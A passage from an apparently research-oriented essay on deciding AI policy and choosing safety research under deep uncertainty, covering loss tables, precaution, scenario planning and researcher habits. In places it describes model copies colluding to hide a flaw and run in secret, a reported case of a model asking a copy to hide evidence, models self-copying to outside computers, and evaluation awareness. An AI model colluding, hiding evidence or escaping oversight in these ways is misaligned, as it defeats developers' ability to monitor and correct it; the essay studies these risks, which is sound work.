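| Loss under monitoring if the danger is real | Expected value favours monitoring when $p$ is | Least regret favours |
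|---|---|---|
| 43 | 5% to 90% | Monitoring |
| 60 | 7% to 57% | Monitoring |
| 70 | 9% to 47% | Monitoring and restriction equally |
| 90 | 23% to 35% | Restriction |
| 95 | Never | Restriction |

This loss can be estimated from how often a warning would come in time and lead to action. If the loss is 43 when that happens and 103 when it doesn't (the full damage plus the cost of monitoring), the average loss is 70 when warnings work 55% of the time and 94 when they work 15%. Below 15%, monitoring is never the best choice on expected value. In July, OpenAI responded to an internal failure and restarted its experiments three days later, which is discouraging but only one case.

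An analyst who distrusts the 55% might list "the danger is real and the warning fails" as a separate possibility. Monitoring's largest regret is then 63, and the regret rule picks restriction even if only one warning in a thousand fails. So the rule doesn't use probabilities, but its result depends heavily on how she lists the possibilities.

### Must a policy help even if the danger is unreal?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any of these estimates of $p$ to justify restrictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they appeal to the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are especially concerned about policies that burden some people more than others, such as a limit on releasing AI models openly, which would require people who benefit from open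 models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. They instead favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer statement of their view, recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, so that society can withstand harms and recover from them.

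Better computer security at AI companies easily passes this test, because it protects against theft whether or not AI threatens humanity. Monitoring in the table fails it, unless side benefits such as catching ordinary faults are worth more than 3. A package of measures that passes might bring a gain of 1 if the danger is unreal and a loss of 85 if it is real. Anyone who puts $p$ above about 9% should prefer monitoring to that package. Narayanan and Kapoor's test is less neutral about the probability than it seems, because it rules out every precaution that would waste money if the danger turned out to be unreal, and most insurance wastes money if the insured event never happens.

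A commenter on the essay accepts that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asks why they shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The commenter adds that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Both points seem right, and the second applies equally to people who are confident that restrictions would reduce the risk. The argument about legitimacy still holds, because it concerns what a government may impose on citizens who disagree. But letting companies build dangerous systems also imposes a risk on citizens who reasonably object.

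Measures that pass both tests are the easiest to agree on. Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts looked for such "no-regrets" actions. Even these measures may not be adopted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for resilience over emergency powers, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

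### The precautionary case

The strongest argument for restricting first is that extinction is irreversible, while a restriction can be lifted. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a treaty against developing superintelligence, proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A country that signs can later withdraw and resume development, but one that refuses can sign later only if the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

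If the government in the table could restrict now and lift the restriction soon after learning that the danger wasn't real, an unnecessary restriction might lose it 3 instead of 30. Restriction would then lose 3 if the danger wasn't real and 40 if it was, and it would do no worse than monitoring in either case.

This requires evidence to arrive during the restriction and officials to lift the restriction in response, and neither is guaranteed. A ban might stop the experiments that would have settled the question, and companies protected by the ban would lobby to keep it. Some harms from delay are also irreversible. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a cure for cancer arriving many years late, after patients have died waiting for it. They also point out that the book needs to show that a treaty is the best response and that countries must sign it now, but argues for this remedy much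 less fully than for the danger.

### When the argument becomes Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the loss from wrongly not believing would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor think people reason the same way when they count every future life that extinction would prevent and conclude that existential risk should always come first.

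The loss table shows how this can happen. If the damage from a catastrophe is multiplied by 100 and the cost of precautions stays the same, monitoring is best when the probability of catastrophe is between 0.05% and 0.9%, and restriction is best above that. If the damage is instead multiplied by a million, restriction is best whenever the probability is above about one in a million. If the damage is infinite, the method can't rank the options at all, because every option leaves some chance of extinction and therefore has an infinite expected loss.

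Nobody can estimate tiny probabilities well enough to act on them, and it is easy to invent an equally unlikely story that supports the opposite action. For example, restricting AI might prevent the one system that could have saved humanity from a plague. But this objection to acting on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to contested estimates of several percent. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, without thinking a house has infinite value. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high should argue that the evidence for it is poor.

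Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that, even if we ignore future generations, a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, so a government needs to know where the 1% came from. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. The first figure would justify far more disruption than the second, but both are finite, unlike the stakes in Pascal's wager.

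Something like the wager can return when a person asks what she can do herself. The risk might be 5%, but her work might lower it by only one in a billion. That would still save, on average, eight of the people alive today, a good result for a career. But she could never measure so small an effect, or be sure that she wasn't making things slightly worse.

### What evidence to ask for

A government that asks for evidence before acting has to decide what kind it will accept. Barrett and colleagues describe how the available evidence changes as a system becomes harder to observe.

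| The system | Evidence available | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and tests can cover its behaviour | Measurements and operating experience | Whether the answer is right, within a known error |
| Exists, but tests can't cover everything | Tests in limited conditions, experience with similar systems | Part of the answer |
| Doesn't exist yet, but is of a familiar kind | Earlier versions, tests of components, established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given theory and precedent |
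| Doesn't exist yet and has no predecessor | Analogies, rates of past transitions, theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning |

Regulators routinely license dangerous systems that nobody has built yet, because those systems have predecessors and a good theory behind them. For superintelligence, regulators have only theoretical arguments. An official who accepts only measurements will conclude that there is no evidence about it, whatever the real risk is, and one who treats a theoretical argument as a measurement will be much too confident.

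Barrett and colleagues recommend designing decisions so that the problem moves up the table, for example by deploying systems gradually. A company could give a new model access to one department's files before giving it access to the whole network. This helps only if a failure in one department would resemble a failure across the network. The usual difficulty with learning from small accidents is that they may not resemble large ones.

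Barrett and colleagues tried their approach on the book's argument and on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI programmer. They found it useful for exposing assumptions but haven't yet tried their proposed tests of whether decision-makers understand what they are approving.

### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives an example of how this fails. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

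The alternative, known as decision making under deep uncertainty, begins with a plan instead of a forecast. Planners invent many scenarios that differ as much as possible and work out how the plan would perform in each. They look for what the scenarios where it fails have in common, change the plan and try again. They want a plan that works acceptably in nearly all the scenarios, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one.

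They also choose signposts, which are observable events that should make them change course, and decide in advance what to do when one occurs. For AI, a signpost might be a model copying itself onto rented computers outside the company that made it. Mengesha and colleagues use this scenario to ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would have to shut the computers down. A government can answer these questions without settling how likely the event is. Lempert (2025) suggests in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that the approach could also help experts, officials and the public talk to one another again.

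Planners still have to decide what counts as acceptable. If the government in the loss table will tolerate a loss of 45, restriction and monitoring are both acceptable, but if it will tolerate only 42, only restriction is. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) find that there are several ways to formulate the rule of looking for plans that are good enough across many scenarios.

Choosing scenarios can also reintroduce probabilities without anyone noticing. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends paying attention to difficult scenarios, because the tools they require often work in easier ones. An emergency contact list does work in easier scenarios, but heavy restriction does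 not, because it results in a loss of 30 if the danger isn't real.

Defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already use this kind of planning. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues have run only a small pilot. They listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and 28 scenarios that might require them, but had time to rate only 13 of the actions, each at most twice. When they ranked those 13 under several decision rules, two came near the top under nearly all of them: getting the relevant institutions moving, and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study found the same, a government could start on those two before deciding how cautious to be.

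The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis. Getting institutions to act met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with 11 of them might be little better off than one with none.

Rich Girven reports that RAND has run 52 crisis exercises based on nine scenarios about human-level AI, with more than 1,400 hours of play by officials, researchers and executives. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show how a real crisis would end. Other ideas are still proposals. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests using software to generate thousands of scenarios. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026)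 want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

### Separating the story from the price

People who invent a frightening scenario are badly placed to judge how likely it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose giving the two jobs to different people. An agency writes a detailed account of one possible disaster, and underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result, and repeats the process for another scenario.

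The benefit comes from harms that an analyst would otherwise miss. If a type of disaster happens $\lambda$ times a year and costs $\xi$ on average, and she has a chance $\pi$ of thinking of it unaided, her estimate of the yearly loss is too low by an average of

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

For a disaster that happens once in a thousand years and costs $500 billion, with $\pi$ at 20%, that is $400 million a year.

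The scenarios have to be specific, partly so that underwriters can find the weak links and partly to show where someone could intervene. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and then needs a laboratory to make it. If the AI company reports the suspicious request, the police can check laboratories before anyone makes the nerve agent.

Underwriters can make large mistakes too. If they think the disaster happens once in a hundred years, they will overstate the loss by $4.5 billion a year, which is much worse than missing $400 million. Carpenter and colleagues accept that anxious underwriters could cause unnecessary restrictions, and warn against adopting the most restrictive rule in response to the most horrific scenario. They think separation will usually help, because sceptical underwriters can give a dramatic story a very low probability.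 That is plausible for car bombs, but underwriters have little experience of AI disasters on which to base their scepticism.

So far, Dark Speculation is a mathematical model and a proposal. The American terrorism insurance programme shows that insurers can price imaginary attacks when the government tells them to, but not that their prices are right, because the attacks haven't happened. Publishing scenarios could also help terrorists, or misaligned AI systems that would prefer to do something nobody has prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them private.

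### Choosing a research project

A researcher can use the same rules to choose between a project that helps a little with several threat models and one that helps a lot with just one. Suppose she is considering three: an AI system that deceives its developers, a terrorist who gets expert help from AI, and an economy that gradually stops needing people. A better way for outsiders to inspect AI companies would be worth 3 whichever of these is the main danger. A method for detecting deception would be worth 12 if deception is the main danger, and nothing otherwise.

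To maximise expected value, she should work on deception if she thinks it is more than 25% likely to be the main danger. The worst-case rule favours inspection, because inspection is always worth something. The regret rule favours deception, because she could miss out on 9 by choosing inspection and only 3 by choosing deception.

Unlike a government, she also has colleagues who can cover what she neglects. If so many people already work on inspection that one more would add 1 instead of 3, working on deception is the better choice above about 8%. A field can be well prepared for several dangers even if each person works on only one, as long as they don't all choose the same one.

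She should also check that a broad project is useful. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, getting institutions to act was helpful in many scenarios but decisive in very few. A project that is supposed to address five threat models may also make little difference to any of them, so she should work out what would change in each case if it succeeded.

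## Working habits for researchers, and whether they help

A researcher who has chosen a project carefully may still never learn whether it reduced the risk. Suppose her team builds an accurate test for deceptive AI systems, which other teams use and hundreds of papers cite. The test searches a model's written reasoning for plans to deceive, but the systems that eventually turn out to be dangerous don't write their plans down. Her field would count the work as a success, and she couldn't tell from the citations that its threat model was wrong.

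### How researchers find out that they are wrong

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Research is easiest to check when the goal is to improve a number, such as a model's score on a programming test. Normal science is harder to check, but a biologist can check whether a hypothesis fits the data, and a mathematician can check whether a proof is correct. Experiments and proofs settle little in conceptual research, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith puts philosophy, futurism and some political debate in this group, and thinks humanity has a much weaker record of making clear progress there.

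A lot of alignment research is normal science. An experimenter can measure whether a new training method makes a model lie less often in a test. But whether the method would still work on a system that could take power is a conceptual question.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about this second kind of question. They consider the plan to have AI agents do most alignment research, and argue that the research could convince a company that a dangerous system was safe even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything. Somebody has to judge what an indirect measurement, such as a score on an honesty test, implies about alignment, and combine many results that may all be wrong for the same reason. People are bad at both tasks and don't reliably notice their mistakes.

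AI agents could make this worse. Training them to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which an agent puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because somebody eventually finds the error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a company would deploy a misaligned system before anyone found a similar mistake in alignment research.

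*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* considers only the final step unusually hard to check. It argues that reviewers can judge as well as in any other field whether a safety paper is technically correct, whether it will lead to further work, and whether a tool is useful if a given threat model is right. Other fields also wait a long time to learn whether their work helped. Alzheimer's researchers can't delay every experiment until there is a cure, and leaded petrol and CFCs were useful products of applied research whose harm became clear only later. Safety research is also not the only field that needs new concepts, since people often describe neuroscience as rich in data and poor in theory.

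This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can tell good safety research from bad, but researchers still get only one attempt at the final step.

One response is to choose problems with better feedback. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer them. It now works on tasks that let it test its methods on today's models. The team still has to judge whether those tasks resemble the danger, and most of the habits that people recommend to researchers are meant to help with that kind of judgement.

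### Three habits applied to one threat model

Many beliefs about AI risk come from deference, which is holding a view because others hold it, without being able to reconstruct the reasons. Some deference is unavoidable, and in a mature field it does little harm. A chemist can do excellent work without asking why chemistry matters. But the value of an AI safety project often depends on a threat model that experts dispute. A researcher who accepts the threat model without understanding the reasons for it can't tell whether the project still makes sense when the facts change.

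The first habit is to write down a threat model from memory, without looking anything up, and mark where it breaks. Suppose a researcher writes this:

> An AI company uses some copies of a model to write its software and other copies to check it. The checkers help the writers hide a flaw. Agents use the flaw to run in secret, and they influence how the company trains its next model. Governments and armies come to depend on later models, and people can no longer take back control.

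She then goes through it sentence by sentence and notes how she knows each thing. She gets stuck on the second sentence, where she had assumed that the checkers would help because they are copies. Two copies with different instructions won't necessarily have the same goal, and she realises she is repeating something a colleague told her. She gets stuck again before the last sentence, because nothing explains how a problem at one company would spread to an army that buys from several. She now has two specific questions to investigate. The habit guards against mistaking familiarity for understanding, since a story she has heard many times feels like one she could explain.

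The second habit is to understand an opponent's view well enough to predict his answers. She picks a critic who has written a lot, reads some of his work, writes down how she expects him to answer a question she hasn't yet seen him discuss, and then looks up his answer or asks him. Suppose the critic is a security engineer who thinks her threat model is overblown. She predicts that if an experiment showed copies of a model covering for one another, he would call the experiment artificial. But he already expects copies to do this, and would have another company's model do the checking. So he accepts her second sentence but thinks the problem is easy to fix. Instead of preparing to defend the experiment, she should find out whether models from different companies would also cover for one another.

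This guards against rebutting only a weak version of the other side's argument. It may not produce agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well but still barely changed their estimates.

The third habit is to trace a few important claims to their sources. Holden Karnofsky calls a thorough version of this a minimal-trust investigation. The researcher remembers that METR caught a model asking a copy of itself to hide evidence. When she looks up METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, she finds that METR was passing on what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI was well placed to know, so its account is still evidence. But the copy may not have agreed to help, and her second sentence depends on the copy agreeing.

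She also remembers that 97 of 100 agents in the attack on Hugging Face had the goal of learning about the test's marker or gaining access to it. She finds that another AI model made this count and that nobody had checked it carefully, so she keeps the claim but relies less on the exact figure.

Claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them, and a researcher can correct for this by tracing them back to their original sources. This is slow, so she should start with the claims her threat model depends on.

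### Showing the basis for a belief, and keeping score

A researcher can save her readers from repeating her work by stating how confident she is and why. People in the field call this reasoning transparency. A reader learns very little from "Copies of a model will cover for each other." It would be better to write, "I think there's about a 60% chance that copies would sometimes cover for each other, based mainly on one company's account of trying to get them to, which I haven't been able to check." If she leaves out the basis for her estimate, a reader may give a guess the same weight as a measurement.

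Some researchers write long reports, which they call worldview investigations, that try to reach a numerical best guess on the largest questions, such as when AI will match human abilities or how hard alignment will be. Carlsmith's six-premise report is an example. People who favour long reports argue that short papers can't cover enough objections to persuade anyone or to support later work. Others prefer to publish shorter pieces one at a time, so that critics can find a mistake in the first before the author writes others that depend on it. A researcher can do both by publishing the pieces first and then combining those that hold up to criticism.

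Recording predictions guards against hindsight bias, which makes people think they expected whatever happened. *Forecasting and estimation*, a guide on a forum for effective altruists, recommends reviewing predictions for systematic mistakes once the answers are known. If a researcher has given many events an 80% chance and only 60% of them have happened, she has been overconfident.

She needs quite a few predictions to see this. Even if each of her 80% forecasts really has an 80% chance of coming true, and the events are unrelated, six or fewer out of ten will come true about 12% of the time. The chance that 30 or fewer out of 50 will come true is only about one in 1,000. She could predict, for example, whether anyone will publish an experiment by the end of next year in which one copy of a model helps another hide a flaw. She can't learn much this way about the last sentence of her threat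 model, because if it comes true, there may be nobody left to check the forecast.

### Technical skill and strategic judgement

People often ask Neel Nanda big questions after his talks on interpretability, such as whether the field will help with alignment at all. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he complains that they take his answers far too seriously. He gets frequent feedback on his research, but a person can hold a bad view about the long-term future for years because they never see evidence that would make them drop it. The big questions also depend on economics, politics and how much companies will pay for safety, and nobody selects interpretability researchers for knowing about these.

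He recommends asking what evidence there is that a person is good at strategic judgement in particular. Impressive papers are only weak evidence of this. In our example, a researcher who has built excellent tools for reading models' internal states might know a great deal about whether copies of a model share the same weaknesses, but that gives her no special insight into how armies buy software.

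Nanda also recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue for each, then combining them. He calls forming your own views valuable but "somewhat overrated", which conflicts with the advice to begin with a blank page. The conflict is smaller if a person keeps two estimates, one from her own reasoning and one that takes into account what others think. The estimate that includes others' views is usually the better guide to action, but her own is more useful to colleagues because it gives them a judgement they don't already have.

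### Believing now what you expect to believe later

Many people become more worried about AI whenever a company releases a better model. Carlsmith, writing soon after GPT-4 came out, thought that some of them were making a mistake he had made too. If they expect better models and know that seeing one would worry them, their current estimate of the risk should already include some of that worry.

In his example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate now should therefore be

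$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

But no such model exists yet and her surroundings look normal, so when someone asks her, she says 10%.

This inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose that from a distance she thinks even a frighteningly capable model would mean only a 20% risk. She agrees that if the model arrives, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. She expects to make $10 on average. When the model does arrive, the risk feels like 50% to her, and she has to sell for $30 something she now values at $50. (Carlsmith ignores the difficulty of collecting the winnings.)

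The rule shows that her numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. She might raise the 10%, or decide that 50% would be an overreaction. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for known biases. For example, a nervous flyer shouldn't raise her current estimate of the chance of a crash just because she knows she will be terrified on the plane.

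The same reasoning limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If $p$ is a person's present probability, then

$$P(\text{her probability later reaches } xp) \le \frac{1}{x}$$

A researcher who puts the risk at $p$ should think there is at most a $p/q$ chance that she will ever put it as high as $q$. Otherwise the average of her possible later beliefs would be higher than $p$. Someone at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million should be at least 99.99% sure that nothing, including an impressive new model or an alarming experiment, will ever move him to even 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

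Carlsmith found this mistake in his own report. He had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did exist. When he imagined facing machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would make him, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

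A predictable rise in worry isn't always a mistake. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign in one mile. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see one and your estimate will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%. Someone who thinks powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in a similar position, and should expect to become somewhat more worried before becoming less worried. But if your estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when you see no sign, either you have learned something surprising or your original numbers weren't what you believed.

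### Biases in both directions

Vivid detail can make a danger seem more likely than it is, and detailed stories of AI takeover may have this effect. A lack of detail can also make a real danger seem unlikely. When Carlsmith began working on AI risk, he couldn't picture it. He once asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives". Years later, he saw a picture of 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. He had already expected somebody to build such a thing, so the picture was almost no new evidence and should barely have changed his view.

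Safety experiments can have the same effect. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study, examines how such experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, for example by creating a small-scale version of the danger. After a striking demonstration, it is useful to ask how likely you thought that result was the day before.

People also neglect scale. A disaster that kills eight billion people doesn't feel a thousand times worse than one that kills eight million, so someone guided by feeling will probably do too little about the larger one. Someone who knows this may overcorrect and judge the larger disaster more likely because the stakes are higher, although the number of people in danger is no evidence about whether the danger is real.

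Normal surroundings can reassure people even when they shouldn't. An AI system may do something that a person once expected to find terrifying, but she hears about it at home, where everything looks normal, and concludes that it can't be what she was afraid of. Carlsmith thinks this happens, but he also thinks the earlier fear was sometimes excessive. Someone whose friends often discuss the end of the world may even find it more comfortable to assume catastrophe.

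People who identify with a position on AI risk find it harder to change their minds, whichever side they are on. A public sceptic who starts to worry will embarrass their allies, and so will a prominent pessimist who becomes hopeful. In a competitive fellowship on AI risk, admitting that you can't explain why AI is dangerous is awkward. The most confused people are therefore the least likely to speak up, and everyone overestimates how well the others understand the arguments.

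Money and careers also bias people both towards and away from concern about AI risk. Donors who fear AI catastrophe fund much of the research on it, and a researcher who decided the risk was negligible might have to find a new job. Staff at AI companies have reasons to stay optimistic. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher recalls a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee describes a large review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Such interests are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false.

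### A close-knit field and its critics

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI safety community as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It traces how the community's ideas spread through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might meet the subject in a reading group, choose a career on advice from a forum, and later write papers that are discussed there, so at each stage the people who judge her ideas may be the people she got them from.

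A few donors, many with ties to effective altruism, supply much of the field's money. This makes agreement within the community weaker evidence for its ideas, though it doesn't make them wrong. Transformer reports that the largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer published its criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

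Transformer describes a paper that applies this criticism to research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares the field to attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. People who fear rogue AI could over-interpret models' behaviour in the same way, especially when a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. The paper argues that the risk is serious enough to deserve more careful evidence.

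Members of the community have several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, another safety organisation, points out that people have usually seen the important papers online before the conference. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Many overworked peer reviewers in computer science also now pass the job to ChatGPT. When someone posted the study by Ahmed and colleagues on a forum popular with safety researchers, one reader replied that he had trouble finding its main conclusion.

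The argument that outside review takes too long is partly circular. A three-month delay matters most if superintelligence is only a few years away, and that is one of the beliefs outsiders ought to examine. But the delay does hurt a paper about a model that its developer will soon replace. Researchers can avoid most of the conflict between speed and review by publishing immediately and submitting the paper for outside review at the same time. Strangers are hard to vet, which is a fair reason to hire acquaintances, but not to have only acquaintances check the results.

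### A proposed code

In July 2026, Navaie proposed turning good habits into duties, with a code of eight principles for safety and alignment research.

| Principle | What a researcher would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Radical transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, except where release would be dangerous |
| 2. Comprehensive integrity | Report failures and null results, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
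| 3. Evidence-proportional claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured support |
| 4. Reproducibility and adversarial verification | Have at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim |
| 5. Stewardship of artefacts | Keep data and models in documented versions that others can find and use |
| 6. Institutionalised scepticism | Publish critics' attempts to break the result alongside the paper |
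| 7. Reflexive uncertainty accounting | Keep an updated list of what is unknown and how much it matters |
| 8. Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation clearly and appoint people to argue the other side |

The code's scoring rules give the eighth principle a different name, "decision relevance", and require researchers to explain what a decision-maker may and may not conclude. Both versions of the principle are sensible, but a journal that adopted the code would have to decide which one to enforce.

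The duties increase with the stakes, so someone with an early idea mainly has to label it as conjecture, while a company that uses a result to justify releasing a model should follow all eight principles. To discourage box-ticking, Navaie suggests independently checking a random selection of important claims. A company that adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore wants journals and regulators to require the code, and funders to spend perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

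The evidence that the field needs such a code is suggestive but limited. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found no independent checks. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and nine had a substantial discussion of remaining uncertainty. The interval for worst-case testing is wide, from 17% to 69%. Navaie also classified all ten papers alone, and the intervals don't allow for classification mistakes.

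A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages contradict this. They are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups, and zero only for papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation. Only full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero in every group. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 83% of the scores. This suggests that other people can apply the rules, but it doesn't show that papers with higher scores are more often right. Navaie says that nobody has validated the code as a way of improving research.

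Following these principles would probably catch many ordinary errors. It would be less likely to catch the mistaken threat model in the paper on deceptive AI. That paper could have public data, survive a hostile replication and score well on most of the principles. The list of unknowns would help only if one of the researchers thought to write "dangerous systems may not put their plans in writing".

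### Do the habits work?

The best evidence is for training in forecasting. In the geopolitical tournaments that Philip Tetlock helped run in the early 2010s, volunteers who got roughly an hour of training in probability made somewhat more accurate forecasts than those who didn't. The questions covered events such as elections and conflicts, and most closed within a year. *Forecasting and estimation* says more generally that with practice "your ability can and should improve". That seems reasonable for questions where people can check their forecasts against the answers as they practise.

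Nobody has shown that the improvement from training carries over to questions about extinction, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's short-range accuracy did not predict their estimates of existential risk. The training may help researchers more with the smaller questions that a threat model depends on, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year.

Support for writing threat models from memory, reconstructing opponents' views and tracing claims comes almost entirely from people who say these habits helped them or their colleagues. This testimony has some value, because people can usually tell when they have found a gap in their reasoning. But people who found the exercises useless have little reason to write about them, and someone may feel much clearer without having become more accurate. Carlsmith's rule, by contrast, follows from the mathematics of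 probability, but we lack evidence that people who try to follow it end up with better estimates.

There is also a reasonable case for doing research first. Fellowships in AI safety typically last 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely enough for one project, and employers can judge a finished paper much more easily than a deeper understanding of the problem. Many researchers develop their best intuitions by running experiments, hitting dead ends and talking to a good mentor. A beginner who spends the whole fellowship questioning the foundations may finish it confused and without a job.

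But experiments mostly teach people whether a method works, and researchers can run them for years without correcting a mistaken threat model. Writing a threat model need not take much time away from experiments. In a fellowship of ten 40-hour weeks, a fellow who spent five hours writing one at the start and five revising it at the end would use 2.5% of her time. She could also compare the two versions to see what the research had taught her about the danger.

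A fellowship programme could test this with little effort by assigning half its fellows at random to do the exercise. At the end, judges who didn't know which fellows had done it could question everyone about a threat model, and the fellows could predict how several well-known researchers would answer new questions. If the exercise group did no better, programmes could safely drop the exercise. If the group did better, the programme would know that the exercise improves understanding, but would still have to follow the fellows for years to see whether it changed which projects they chose.
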